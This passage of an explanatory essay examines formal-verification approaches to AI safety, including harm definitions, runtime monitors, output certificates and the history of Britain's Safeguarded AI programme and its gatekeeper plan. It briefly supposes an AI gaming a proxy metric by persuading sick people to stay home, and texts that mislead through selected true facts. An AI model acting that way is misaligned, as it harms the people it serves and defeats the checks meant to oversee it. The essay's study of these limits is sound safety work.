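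The system that people use may also differ from the one in the proof. A hospital that buys a verified synthesizer needs reason to believe that the machine's circuits and software are the ones described in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann treats this as an open problem and hopes to adapt methods from supply-chain security and secure computing. Where such methods fail, a proof would have to come with regular physical inspections.

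Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicts and hands control to a backup system when the two differ. This works well if errors show up quickly and a safe fallback exists, as with the tank. It would do little to protect against a harmful molecule whose effects appear months later.

### Two language definitions and a definition of harm

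CompCert's theorem depends on definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language. Experts can read and test these definitions, and can usually settle disagreements about them by checking the C standard, a processor manual or a real processor.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm in an appendix. It gives every outcome a utility from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and sets a default utility that represents what one would normally expect. An action then causes harm if:

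```
utility(actual outcome)  <  default utility
and some other action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility
```

Suppose an AI recommends a drug and the patient partly recovers, an outcome with a utility of 0.6. Another drug would have led to a full recovery, with a utility of 0.9. The AI did harm if the default utility is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. No manual or experiment can determine the right default, and doctors, patients and insurers might each choose a different one.

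The definition also depends on what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. CompCert's theorem compares two programs that people can run, whereas a judgement of harm compares the actual outcome with one that never happened, so it can only be as good as the world model that supplies the alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

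It may be possible to replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of hospital visits. But a substitute that works in ordinary conditions can fail once an AI starts optimizing for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. For example, an AI could reduce hospital visits by persuading sick people to stay at home.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that this difficulty isn't specific to their approach, because most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. Both points are fair, but developers can train a model on a rough objective, test it and correct what they don't like, whereas a proof provides no assurance beyond its specification. If the specification defines harm slightly wrongly, a system that provably meets it could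 still cause harm.

Sometimes people can avoid defining the difficult concept. Nobody can write an exact specification for recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, because that would require a formula for what pedestrians look like. But engineers can specify that the car as a whole doesn't hit anyone, using positions and speeds. The proof then has to allow for the camera's mistakes, for example by assuming that it misses a pedestrian for no more than a certain time.

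### Proving the output and leaving the model unproved

The most practical version of these ideas is to prove properties of each result an AI produces, rather than of the AI itself. This works for tasks where people can state exactly what counts as an acceptable result and model the system in which the result has its important effects, and where a checker can confirm the result with reasonable effort.

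| What the AI produces | What a checker could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A translation of a program from C to Rust | The new program behaves as the old one did | Whether the old program did what its users wanted |
| A controller for a pump or a power grid | The system stays within its limits under all the disturbances in the model | Disturbances outside the model |
| A delivery schedule | Every order arrives on time, given the stated stocks and travel times | Whether the stated figures are correct |
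| A proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the theorem people wanted |
| Advice to a member of the public | Calculations and quotations in the text | What the reader will do, and with what result |

The AI can supply a certificate with a controller to make its work easier to check. A common kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, like an energy. If the number always falls until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there. For example, if a controller halves a drone's tilt at every step, the square of the tilt can serve as the Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so the drone levels out. People often can't find such a function by hand for complicated systems, but they can train a neural network to represent one.

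The checker still has to confirm that the number falls in every state, including those the AI never tried. If the controller or the certificate is a neural network, the check runs into the same size limits as the ACAS Xu proofs. That is a reason to have the AI write a controller in ordinary code where possible.

Open-ended advice does not meet the first two conditions. "This medicine is safe for adults" could be good advice for most readers and fatal for one with an allergy. A checker would need to know who is reading, what they already believe and what they will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. They also consider an alternative rule, that the AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that would require reliably reading a neural network's beliefs, which nobody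 can do for the networks behind today's chatbots.

Persuasion is even harder to verify, because a text can mislead even if every sentence in it passes a check. Someone who wants to discourage vaccination could list ten real side effects, cite a reliable source for each, and never mention how rare they are. A fact-checking program could approve all ten claims. The harm comes from the choice of facts and its effect on the reader, and no existing specification describes either.

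Checking outputs also restrains only the AI systems whose operators use the checks. Hatfield-Dodds warns that as soon as a company releases an AI as a tool, somebody will repeatedly ask it which action to take next and connect the answers to a robot, which turns the tool into an agent. The proofs about its earlier outputs would remain valid, but they would not cover the robot's actions.

### What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed

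Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest publicly documented test of these ideas. It began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in industry. Another aim was to create a consensus that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a "gatekeeper", a checkpoint like the one on the tank.

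By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications with quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that one team, which worked on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain.

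ARIA then cancelled large parts of the plan. Just before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped a competition to select a team to train specialized AI. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think he would probably choose no one, because he expected leading AI companies to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes that £18 million moved from this work to the tools.

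The agency also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might stay out of public hands. A gatekeeper offers little protection against an AI that anyone can run without one. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

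The new projects are much closer to CompCert and seL4. ARIA (2026) describes the benefit of formal methods as "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offers £20 million to teams that use AI to verify important software. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves. The call also invites teams to attack the results, which is sensible given how many errors were found in the unproved parts of Axon. ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

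ARIA's programme moved from physical systems, where the world model is the hard part, to software, where people can often write an exact one. The reasons ARIA gives for the change do not include the gatekeeper failing a technical test, so it would be wrong to conclude that it did. The programme's published plans describe tools, mathematical models and funded projects, but no working gatekeeper for a leading AI model.

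The tools reflect the experience with xv6, where proofs became easy to produce but the statements people had to read still took considerable work. Ammann expects people to rely increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI agents write more of the proofs. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people audit them, for example by showing unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also lists as an open question how much the approach depends on the AI systems being reliable and well-intentioned.
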